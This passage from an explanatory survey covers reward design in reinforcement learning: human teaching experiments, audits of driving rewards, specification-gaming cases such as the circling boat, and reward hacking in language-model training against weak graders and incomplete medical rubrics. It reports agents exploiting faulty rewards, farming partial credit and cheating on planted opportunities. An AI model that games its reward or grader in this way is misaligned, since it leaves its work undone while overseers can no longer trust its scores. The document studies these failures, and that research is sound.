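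If graspability is already given as the feature that matters and the robot only has to find the cut-off, two photographs are enough, one of an object just above the cut-off and one of an object just below it. No participant started near the cut-off. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable and six with the least graspable. Fourteen worked inwards from both ends of the graspability range, fourteen worked along it from one end, and three showed only graspable objects. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, so the experiment shows how people teach but not how well their teaching works.

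Khan and colleagues argue that starting at the extremes makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Two objects near the cut-off are almost equally graspable but may differ in colour, weight and many other ways, so the robot could mistake any of these differences for the rule. In their mathematical model, each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the learner picks at random from all the one-feature rules that fit the examples so far. If there are nine irrelevant features, and they differ between the two examples by the average amount, the learner misclassifies about 44 percent of new objects after two examples from the extremes, compared with 50 percent, no better than guessing, after two from the cut-off.

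Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, let people change a curriculum during training. At set points, a user looked at the agent's progress and made the task easier, harder or left it unchanged. In one task, the agent had to cross a grid with up to five obstacles. Agents that trained on the full task from the start failed when there were more than three obstacles, while those with a human guide could cross with all five.

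Another task was to get over a wall. The agent could jump a low wall directly, but for the highest walls it had to climb onto a box first. When a simple program raised the wall at fixed intervals, the agent got good at low walls but then failed to learn to use the box. When one user designed the curriculum, the agent did clearly better than one trained only on the full task. With another user's curriculum, it did about the same or slightly worse. Both users' agents did much better than the agent trained on the fixed schedule.

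Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they had few users. The comparison also favored people, because the fixed schedule did not adjust to how the learner was doing. Part of the schedule's problem was a grain error. It treated "get over the wall" as one skill that gradually gets harder, but high walls require a different skill.

These experiments suggest that people are better at ordering tasks than at deciding what each step is worth, although none of them had the same people do both. In most of them, people could see what made a task hard, such as extra rooms or a higher wall, whereas the algebra teachers had to guess. Peng and colleagues also set a lower standard, comparing people's curricula with random ones or none at all, while Booth and colleagues compared people's reward functions with the best possible policy. A mediocre curriculum can meet the lower standard, and if it wastes time,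 the learner can still practise the target task afterwards. But one wrong value in a reward function can make the best policy useless, however long the learner trains.

### Rewards as messages

Designers usually write a reward function before training starts, but people can also reward a learner during training. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, studied what such teachers expect a reward to do. Teachers might expect the learner to try to collect as much reward as possible, or to take each reward as a message meaning "that was the right thing to do".

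To find out, they asked people to train a simulated dog in a garden of nine tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a house in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are flower beds. In the first experiment, 39 people saw every possible single move, each by a different dog, and responded to each one on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

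A dog can return to where it started by going up, up and right along the path, down and down through the flower beds, and then left. A teacher who rewards good moves and punishes bad ones will give four rewards, for the three moves along the path and the one out of the flower beds, and two punishments, for the moves in the flower beds. On average, the participants' responses to this circuit added up to +1.20, so a dog that wanted as much reward as possible could go round for ever without entering the house. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem about step rewards rules out this kind of loop with a net reward.

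Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one such loop. Thirty-five said a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing at all, so they didn't think the punishments would put a dog off the loop. About 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. About 16 others rewarded any move onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise just by walking back and forth. Most of this second group had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the goal. In their earlier report on the experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues found only one participant whose feedback fitted the idea of reward as payment.

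These people were judging isolated moves, and a teacher who works with one dog for longer might gradually withdraw the rewards. In another experiment, 41 people each trained a single dog that was programmed to improve however people trained it. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days in the game, the circuit earned an average of +0.19, which wasn't significantly different from zero. Rewards for steps along the path had fallen but were still positive, so other loops may still have given a net reward.

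Three further studies, with 180 people in each, used learners that actually responded to feedback. Some tried to collect as much reward as possible, and others treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted. Both kinds learned to keep to the path. The learners that treated feedback as evidence usually went on into the house, but the reward-maximising ones often stayed outside and kept collecting rewards on the path. Their teachers didn't cut the rewards for path steps any more than the other teachers did. In one study, they even gave slightly more to the learners that were best at planning how to exploit them.

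Ho and colleagues also simulated teachers that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished the dog for stepping into the flower beds or walking backwards. These teachers taught every kind of learner, including the reward-maximising ones, within the same limits.

The participants' approach makes more sense with human learners. A parent who praises a child for walking to the bathroom doesn't expect her to keep walking there for more praise. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people respond to punishment as a signal to interpret. People also expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a painful one.

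Ho's participants hadn't been told how their learners worked, but most of Booth's were studying reinforcement learning and still graded states one at a time. If the habit is this hard to break, changing the learner may be easier. Peng and colleagues' simulated dog already treated rewards and punishments as evidence about which task its trainer had in mind. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on a correct model of how people give feedback.

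### Checking a reward function before training

Designers who keep ordinary rewards can check whether the totals favour the behaviour they want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of recorded attempts from best to worst. The tool ranks the same attempts by their total proposed reward, then uses a version of Kendall's τ to calculate how well the two rankings match, a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

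Suppose a reward function for a self-driving car gives a total of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that has a 10 percent risk of crashing then earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks risky driving above staying parked, while a sensible person would do the opposite. The four cases (a safe trip, risky driving, staying parked and a crash) form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67, from which the designer can tell that something is wrong.

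The same calculation could have exposed P25's mistake. Over 200 steps, an agent that only drinks collects up to 60 points, and a recording of it would rank well above many in which the agent eats. But the tool can only reveal this if the recordings include such an agent. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different reward functions.

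Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tested the tool on Hungry Thirsty, using reward functions that Booth's participants had written. They saw two reward functions at a time and chose the one they thought would train the better agent. They were right 65 percent of the time when they had only the reward values and the ranked recordings, and 93 percent when they could also see the coefficient. The ranking came from the task metric itself, so these figures apply to an expert who never makes a mistake. They also exclude the time needed to produce a ranking.

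In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task than choosing between two finished reward functions. The practitioners, who all had a master's degree or a PhD, set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. For each of 15 pairs of video clips, they could see the total reward for each attempt and which clip an expert preferred. Six of them also saw the coefficient, updated after every change to the weights.

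Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts in the group with the coefficient and 20 percent in the group without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The standard error in the group without the coefficient was also 20 percentage points, which with five people is possible only if one person's reward function succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. Those four could check each pair of clips themselves, so having the information wasn't enough for them to find good weights.

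Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program fit the reward function directly to the expert's preferences.

Neither experiment tested for omission errors. The spacecraft study assumed that the eight weighted features were enough to describe a good landing, and no choice of weights can make up for a missing feature. A robot might help its user find what is missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot arm that should hold a mug upright and close to the table, and keep it away from a laptop and people. If its reward function leaves one of these goals underspecified, the robot explains which one and asks for demonstrations that address it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about which of two movements the user prefers, and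 each answer affects what the robot asks next.

A designer can also have the right goals but wrong beliefs about the machine. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) analyses a person who accepts a reward function only if every policy she thinks it could produce would meet her expectations. She judges this from her beliefs about the task and the robot's abilities. If she thinks the robot can lift a parcel over a barrier and it can't, a reward function that looks right to her may lead the real robot to do something else. The paper proves that in some cases no reward function can both satisfy her and work on the real robot. She then has to correct her beliefs about the robot before rewriting the rewards can help.

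## Case reports from games, robots and driving software

The people in those experiments worked on tasks someone else had set. Researchers have also reported mistakes in reward functions they wrote or chose for their own systems.

### A bicycle, a boat and a block

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. If the reward were 1 for each metre gained, a circle ten metres across would earn about 10 per lap, because the half that leads away from a distant goal carries no penalty. Subtracting 1 for each metre lost would bring the total for the lap to zero, by the same cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe.

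OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent rewarded for its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players. OpenAI suggested fixes such as imitating human players or having people rate some attempts, but didn't report testing them on this agent.

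In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the circling to a badly designed shaping reward. But OpenAI hadn't added a reward for the targets, which were already part of the game's score. Its researchers had used a score designed for human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race regardless of how it is scored.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. At one stage, they based the reward for lifting the brick on the height of its underside. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised the underside without picking the brick up.

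Popov and colleagues also mention two less famous failures. In one, the arm learned a grip that earned the rewards for reaching and grasping but was no use for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

Popov and colleagues' later reward functions gave 0.125 per step for having the fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding it above the table and 1 for having it stacked. In a 150-step attempt, an arm that only held the brick could earn at most 37.5, while one that stacked it by step 50 would earn at least 100. Stacking therefore earned more, but arms trained on these three rewards never got beyond grasping. They learned the whole task only when the researchers added rewards that rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second.

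Changing where each attempt started worked even better. When attempts began at points along a successful run, the arm needed a reward only for stacking. It learned the task within a million steps, compared with just under ten million for the best shaped reward without this help. The successful runs came from an arm that had already learned the task, so this fix requires someone to solve or demonstrate the task first.

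Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of this general kind by 2020. These cases prove that a designer's error can affect how a trained system behaves. The boat is a clear example, because circling earned more reward than finishing the race. But a list of failures can't show how often faulty rewards cause trouble. People add a case when a system does something strange, and nobody counts the faulty rewards that did no harm. Many failures probably also go unreported because the designer notices them and quickly fixes the reward.

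### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, started from publications instead of failures. They gathered every paper on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars that they could find at the top robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving, for a total of 19. They arbitrarily picked ten to examine in detail, usually with the help of the papers' authors. These ten included the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox discussed in his lecture.

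The researchers devised eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

| Problem to look for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Shaping with no guarantee that it is safe | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Ranking two trips differently from people | 7 of 9 |
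| Tolerating too much risk | 9 of 9 |
| A loophole that trained cars exploit | One mild example |
| Leaving out an outcome that matters | No count |
| Counting the same outcome twice | No count |
| Tuning the reward by trial and error | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Leaving details of the training problem out of the paper | 9 of 10 |

The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. These are rough guides to good driving, and they are sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The mild loophole came from a racing game, in which the car took worse lines through the track because its reward function rewarded it for staying in the middle.

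For the ranking check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the parked car. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten papers because a collision seemed impossible in the tenth.

One of the nine reward functions came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It pays 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of added speed. It deducts 2 if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 if a collision damages it completely. On a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h, the totals are:

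- 1,003 for completing the trip;
- 501 for crashing halfway;
- 0 for staying parked.

The penalty for the damage itself equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A trained car still has a reason to avoid crashing, because a crash also forfeits the reward for the other half of the trip. The reward function gives the wrong incentive when driving is so dangerous that the car shouldn't set off at all.

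### How much risk is worth taking?

The two reward functions that scored the parked car above the crash could still score a very risky trip above staying parked. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the crash risk at which driving and staying parked earn the same average reward.

One of the two was for crossing an intersection. It deducts 0.01 for every fifth of a second, deducts 10 for a collision and pays 1 for reaching the other side. Suppose a safe crossing takes four seconds, a crash happens halfway through, and a car that doesn't move runs out of time after 20 seconds. The totals are:

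- crossing safely: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8;
- crashing: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1;
- staying put: −100 × 0.01 = −1.

If p is the probability of crossing safely, the car earns the same by setting off as by staying put when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835. Setting off is therefore the better choice under this reward function if the car crashes on fewer than about one attempt in six. At that rate, the car makes about five safe 20-metre crossings per crash, or one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

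Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would still be worthwhile with about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

The comparison is strict for the intersection reward, because intersections are more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary roads. One of the nine reward functions was for the racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues had to assume some of the route lengths, and left out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. But only very different assumptions would make one crash in six attempts acceptable.

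Knox and colleagues accept that a large collision penalty can teach a beginner never to move, which a designer might give as a reason to keep the penalty small. A small penalty may suit a beginner, but it is too weak for a car that has learned to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves.

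The audit examined reward functions, not how cars behaved on the road. It found no catastrophic loopholes like the boat's, possibly because designers had removed them through trial and error before publication. Most of the papers with shaped rewards didn't report their trained cars' returns, so it is hard to tell whether a crash came from a bad reward function or from incomplete learning.

Like Booth and colleagues, Knox and colleagues would keep the real objective separate from any rewards added to help learning. Knox later suggested plotting the total reward with and without these additions during training, so that the designer can see if the first rises while the second doesn't. But even the real objective is hard to write down. If a car earns reward in proportion to the distance covered, always stopping halfway earns as much as completing half the trips and cancelling the rest. Most passengers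 would much rather have their trip cancelled than be left halfway. Knox and colleagues propose weighing different outcomes by expressing them all in money. American regulators already do this for small risks of death, using a figure of $11.6 million per life in 2020.

Driving researchers have continued to use similar rewards. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives a reward of 1.5 per unit of forward distance and deducts 5 for a collision. If the unit is a metre, a collision cancels the reward for about 3.3 metres of progress. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still rewards distance, speed and staying near the lane centre, in addition to the outcome. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a bonus for every time step without a collision, which a car could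 presumably also earn by staying parked.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers often defined their objectives poorly, and called for a standard way to validate them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), combining a lane-centre reward with a safety reward can leave a car stuck behind slow traffic.

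### Nine faulty rewards, including the harmless ones

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine faulty rewards to find out when such rewards do harm. They called the reward used in training the *proxy reward* and the one expressing the real objective the *true reward*. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, with the largest at least a hundred times the size of the smallest, and checked whether the true reward fell as network size increased.

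| Simulated task | Fault in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Road traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid policy | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
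| Covid policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid*, a video game | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the network controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway kept moving fast, which raised the average speed, but the average commuting time also rose because the stopped cars never got anywhere. A designer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of this change.

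The shooting penalty did not hurt the performance of larger networks. They shot less but steered better, so they survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay alive without shooting.

Training time and precision of control mattered as well as network size. The *Riverraid* proxy that underweighted smooth movement counts as harmless in the table, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. In a traffic task, more precise control of the cars also lowered the true reward.

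Some of the harm depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the real objective. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment was worse when judged by total cost, but a patient who cares more about health than money might well choose it. The traffic result is easier to accept as a failure, since hardly anyone would want a car to wait on a slip road indefinitely.

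In most of the tasks where Pan and colleagues checked, attempts with a higher proxy reward also tended to have a higher true reward, even after training had produced a harmful policy. A designer could therefore compare the two rewards on ordinary attempts, find them correlated, and still end up with such a policy by training hard on the proxy.

As a possible safeguard, the researchers compared each new policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had already checked. None of their detectors worked reliably. Each scored below 60 percent on at least one task, on a measure where random guessing scores 50 percent.

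*Correlated Proxies* (2024) revisits the traffic, Covid and insulin tasks and suggests why comparing two policies' actions can fail to reveal exploitation. The policies can choose similar actions at each step and still end up in very different situations. In the insulin task, comparing the situations revealed the exploitation better than comparing the actions did.

Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so their finding of five harmful proxies out of nine doesn't estimate how often real designers' mistakes cause harm. But similar sudden changes with model size have since appeared in language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) exploited a faulty reward in 8 percent of cases, while several models with 7 to 8 billion did so in 45 to 50 percent.

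Researchers can also count how often an agent could cheat but doesn't. *CheatBench* (2026) gives current AI agents tasks in coding, mathematics, office work and other fields that contain planted opportunities to cheat. Cheating was common. Even an agent that ignores every planted opportunity may take one that the test's designers didn't think of.

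## What the records of language-model training show

The faulty rewards in games and driving software were mostly short formulas. A language model's reward usually comes from a grader, which can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code. Medical advice and online shopping are harder to grade, so designers break a good result into parts that a grader can check. They reward individual steps of reasoning, ask experts to write *rubrics* (lists of criteria), or build imitation websites where a program can check what the model did. They also choose the order of the training tasks. Some of the evidence about these choices comes from experiments and audits, but much of it is developers' recollections of what went wrong.

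### How a grade changes a model

The Chinese developer DeepSeek described its training in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0 (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*).

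The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, then, ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A is therefore 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one, so training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the model always passes or always fails a question, every attempt gets the same reward, and the algorithm has no difference to learn from.

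On AIME 2024, a contest for strong American high-school students, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its attempts became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although it wasn't directly rewarded for either. DeepSeek still made some decisions about the order of training. After 8,200 steps, it doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both accuracy and length rose sharply.

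### Paying for the answer or for the steps

DeepSeek checked answers with fixed rules because it had found that, in large-scale training, a model learns to exploit a neural-network grader. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it also skipped the usual earlier stage in which a model imitates worked answers, because it suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". DeepSeek adds in an appendix that people's answers for this stage often leave out explicit reflection and verification. If so, these answers contain omission errors, like the surgeons' explanations that left out decisions. But DeepSeek didn't count the omissions, and its evidence that they do harm is indirect.

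DeepSeek trained another version of the model to imitate a few thousand examples of conversational, human-style reasoning, and this did no lasting damage to its AIME score. The version scored only 59.0 percent before reinforcement learning, which seems to support the suspicion, but DeepSeek attributes that score to the small number of examples. After reinforcement learning it scored 74.0 percent, and the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8 percent.

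DeepSeek-R1-Zero also started with some human reasoning patterns. Its base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and on some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before the first AI models trained to reason at length. With answer-only rewards, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the conventionally trained version. This is better evidence that such rewards can teach reasoning, though it doesn't show that human examples would have held the model back.

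DeepSeek had also tried a *process reward model*, which is a model trained to score each step of a solution. It lists three problems:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive at scale.
- The model being trained learns to exploit the step scorer, which then needs retraining.

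A step is hard to define because it is unclear how finely to divide the reasoning. A robot's designer can at least point to the moment when the gripper closes, but a line of argument has no such natural boundaries. DeepSeek's list is a recollection and gives no figures, and the company says its failure doesn't show that the method can't work.

Two years earlier, step scoring had looked like the better choice. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They used the labels to train a process reward model and compared it with an *outcome reward model*, trained only on whether each solution reached the right answer. They were concerned partly that a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which a reward for the answer alone then reinforces.

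The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities together. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.95 at every step would score about 0.60. When the researchers used these scores to pick one solution from many attempts at each problem, the chosen solutions were correct for 78.2 percent of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, step scoring picked a correct answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for outcome scoring and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of scorer on the same solutions, and step scoring again did better.

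Lightman and colleagues did not train the problem-solving model on these scores. They used them to choose among finished attempts, which is an easier test because the solver doesn't adapt to the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek also found that its step scorer ranked finished attempts well, but decided that the benefit in training didn't justify the extra computation. The two accounts are therefore compatible. A 2022 study of primary-school mathematics had already found that step and outcome supervision led to similar final performance.

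A theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) has since weakened the case for step rewards. It states that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from graded steps, apart from a factor that grows as a fixed power of the number of steps. Earlier reasoning suggested that the gap might grow exponentially. The theorem assumes that the training data cover good solutions well enough. Data from a parcel robot that acts at random don't meet this condition, but data from a language model trained on many worked solutions may come much closer.

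The same paper proves that if a grader can check final answers, a suitable step reward can be calculated from outcomes. The reward for a step is its *advantage*, which is how much it changes the chance of eventual success. If the model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts from one point and in 50 percent after the next step, the reward for that step is 0.2. These rewards add up like potential-based ones, so the model can't increase its total reward by undoing a step and repeating it.

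Outcome rewards are now the usual choice, and Yang and colleagues report that nearly all methods assign credit from the full result. Researchers still test step rewards, partly because people can't always check a final answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a comparison of the two in small models, notes that step feedback can encourage overly long or unnecessary reasoning unless the designer also constrains the whole solution.

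### Agents that collect points and never finish

Designers are most tempted to reward individual steps when a model has to act for a long time before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes an agent that has to fill in a web form, reach the review page and submit it. If each filled field earns points, the agent learns to fill in fields repeatedly and never submits the form. This is the same means-as-ends error as in the example of the robot that keeps picking up its parcel. Verma gives no measurements for the web agent, so the example is a practitioner's warning rather than a result.

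Verma reports figures for an agent that answered questions by searching. Its reward summed points for a correct answer, for basing the answer on retrieved text, for keeping costs down and for avoiding repeated searches. During training, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent, but the total reward held steady at 0.50 because the agent improved on the easier parts of the reward.

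The remedy was to pay for the other qualities only when the answer was right. Verma measured correctness with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 according to how many words the answer shares with the reference, and used this reward:

R = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (other rewards)

The sigmoid function turns an F1 of 1 into about 0.73, so a perfect answer earns 1 plus 73 percent of the other rewards. An answer with an F1 of 0 earns nothing, however well the agent searched. Verma reports that this version worked.

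Paying only on success brings back the problem of sparse rewards. Suppose an agent completes one web form in every hundred attempts, and the algorithm compares 16 attempts at a time. About 85 percent of the groups (0.99¹⁶) will contain no success, and in those groups every attempt scores zero, even if some came much closer than others. Verma therefore divides the rewards according to when they should be paid:

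- Rewards and penalties for valid commands, safety and avoiding loops always apply.
- Progress earns a reward only if the environment confirms it. The form must contain the right values, and a click on a field isn't enough.
- Efficiency and similar qualities earn a reward only after success or confirmed progress. Early in training, the designer can phase this condition in gradually.

This arrangement stops an agent from scoring well on intermediate points alone, but unlike potential-based shaping, it doesn't guarantee that the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. If a successful agent can get more reward by taking an unnecessary step, the best policy still includes that step.

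Verma's own checks also show how uncertain the search agent's figures are. Verma evaluated one version of the agent twice, with 500 questions each time, and measured its accuracy at 30.8 and 23.1 percent, but hasn't been able to explain the difference. That difference is larger than the fall in exact matches, so the fall is convincing only if both of its figures came from the same evaluation. Verma calculates that, given the usual variation between training runs, a designer needs about 16 runs of each version to establish a five-point improvement.

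### Rubrics written by experts

Experts can write criteria for what a good answer to an open-ended question should contain. In *PRBench* (2025), finance and legal experts did this for a large collection of questions. They gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults. Each criterion had to test one thing, have a true-or-false answer, and be clear enough that most readers would agree on it. Together, the criteria were supposed to cover every aspect of a perfect response.

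The largest collection of medical rubrics is HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). This is expensive, so developers increasingly have language models write the rubrics.

In training, a grader model checks an answer against each criterion. A typical scoring rule adds the weights of the good qualities present and the faults avoided, then divides by the total weight, ignoring minus signs. Take a made-up rubric for a question about a child's fever:

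| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains when to seek emergency care | 5 |
| Recommends plenty of fluids | 3 |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 |

An answer scores (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75 if it explains when to seek emergency care, doesn't mention fluids and doesn't recommend aspirin. It still scores 0.75 if it also recommends a hundred times the correct dose of paracetamol, because no criterion covers the dose.

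Quality checks can miss such gaps. In *PRBench*, independent experts agreed with 93.9 percent of the criteria, but experts can agree with every criterion on a list that omits important ones. *Claw-Eval* (2026) describes a more relevant audit, in which two people reviewed the rubrics for each of 180 tasks for AI agents and judged that the vast majority covered the key conditions for success. This is evidence against assuming that rubrics usually have many gaps. However, the reviewers could have missed the same things as the rubric writers, and success at an agent's task may be easier to define than the quality of medical advice.

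### What clinicians' rubrics miss

To test rubric coverage, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took a model's answers to medical questions and had a second model insert one error into each. They then scored both versions with the rubric that clinicians had written for the question. The second model inserted the errors without regard to the rubric's criteria. There were 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented evidence.

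Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, checked a sample of 117 pairs. In about 80 percent of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or care. Yet the most common result was that both versions received the same score.

The researchers summarised the results as the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting ties as half. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. HealthBench's rubrics reached 0.599, which is about what the result would be if the original won 30 pairs in 100, lost 10 and tied 60. The result was close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, a newer collection whose questions have an average of about two criteria each, compared with more than eleven in the HealthBench sample.

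The rubrics scored the original higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. They often covered advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care, because a clinician can anticipate that mistake. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors they detected least well, although the reviewers agreed that these errors could change a patient's care.

Unlike surgeons, who leave out some of their own steps when they explain an operation, the clinicians who wrote these rubrics left out errors that a bad answer might contain. No finite list could include them all. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of planted error, detection improved, reaching 90.6 percent for invented evidence. But they knew in advance which errors to look for, and the graders also flagged some genuine studies as fabricated.

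Searching for outside evidence helped catch errors the rubrics had missed. In 380 tied pairs, the search-based checker selected the planted error for checking 89 percent of the time and marked it as unsupported in 87.5 percent of those cases. It also found unsupported claims in 55 percent of the original answers. Some of these may have been real mistakes, since nobody had verified the originals.

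This experiment involved only evaluation, not training. It shows that a grader using clinicians' rubrics would often give the same reward to a dangerous answer and a safe one.

### What a model learns from an incomplete rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with a rubric for each question. A language model graded the answers during training. Afterwards, three stronger models from different developers graded the same answers, so the researchers could separate the grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubric.

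When a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, was used for training, the training reward rose sharply while the stronger graders' scores levelled off. When GPT-4o-mini marked a criterion as newly met, all three stronger graders rejected that judgment 39 percent of the time early in the medical training and 65 percent of the time by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

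The weak grader tended to give undeserved credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without saying it, or were merely on the right topic. This is one reason for the rule in *PRBench* that each criterion should test a single thing. A criterion that asks for both a diagnosis and the reason for it is a grain error, because a careless grader may give full credit for the diagnosis alone.

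Better grading didn't solve the whole problem. The researchers took the medical model trained with the better grader and asked the three strong models to compare its answers with those from before training. When the judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. Their ratings, on a seven-point scale, suggest why:

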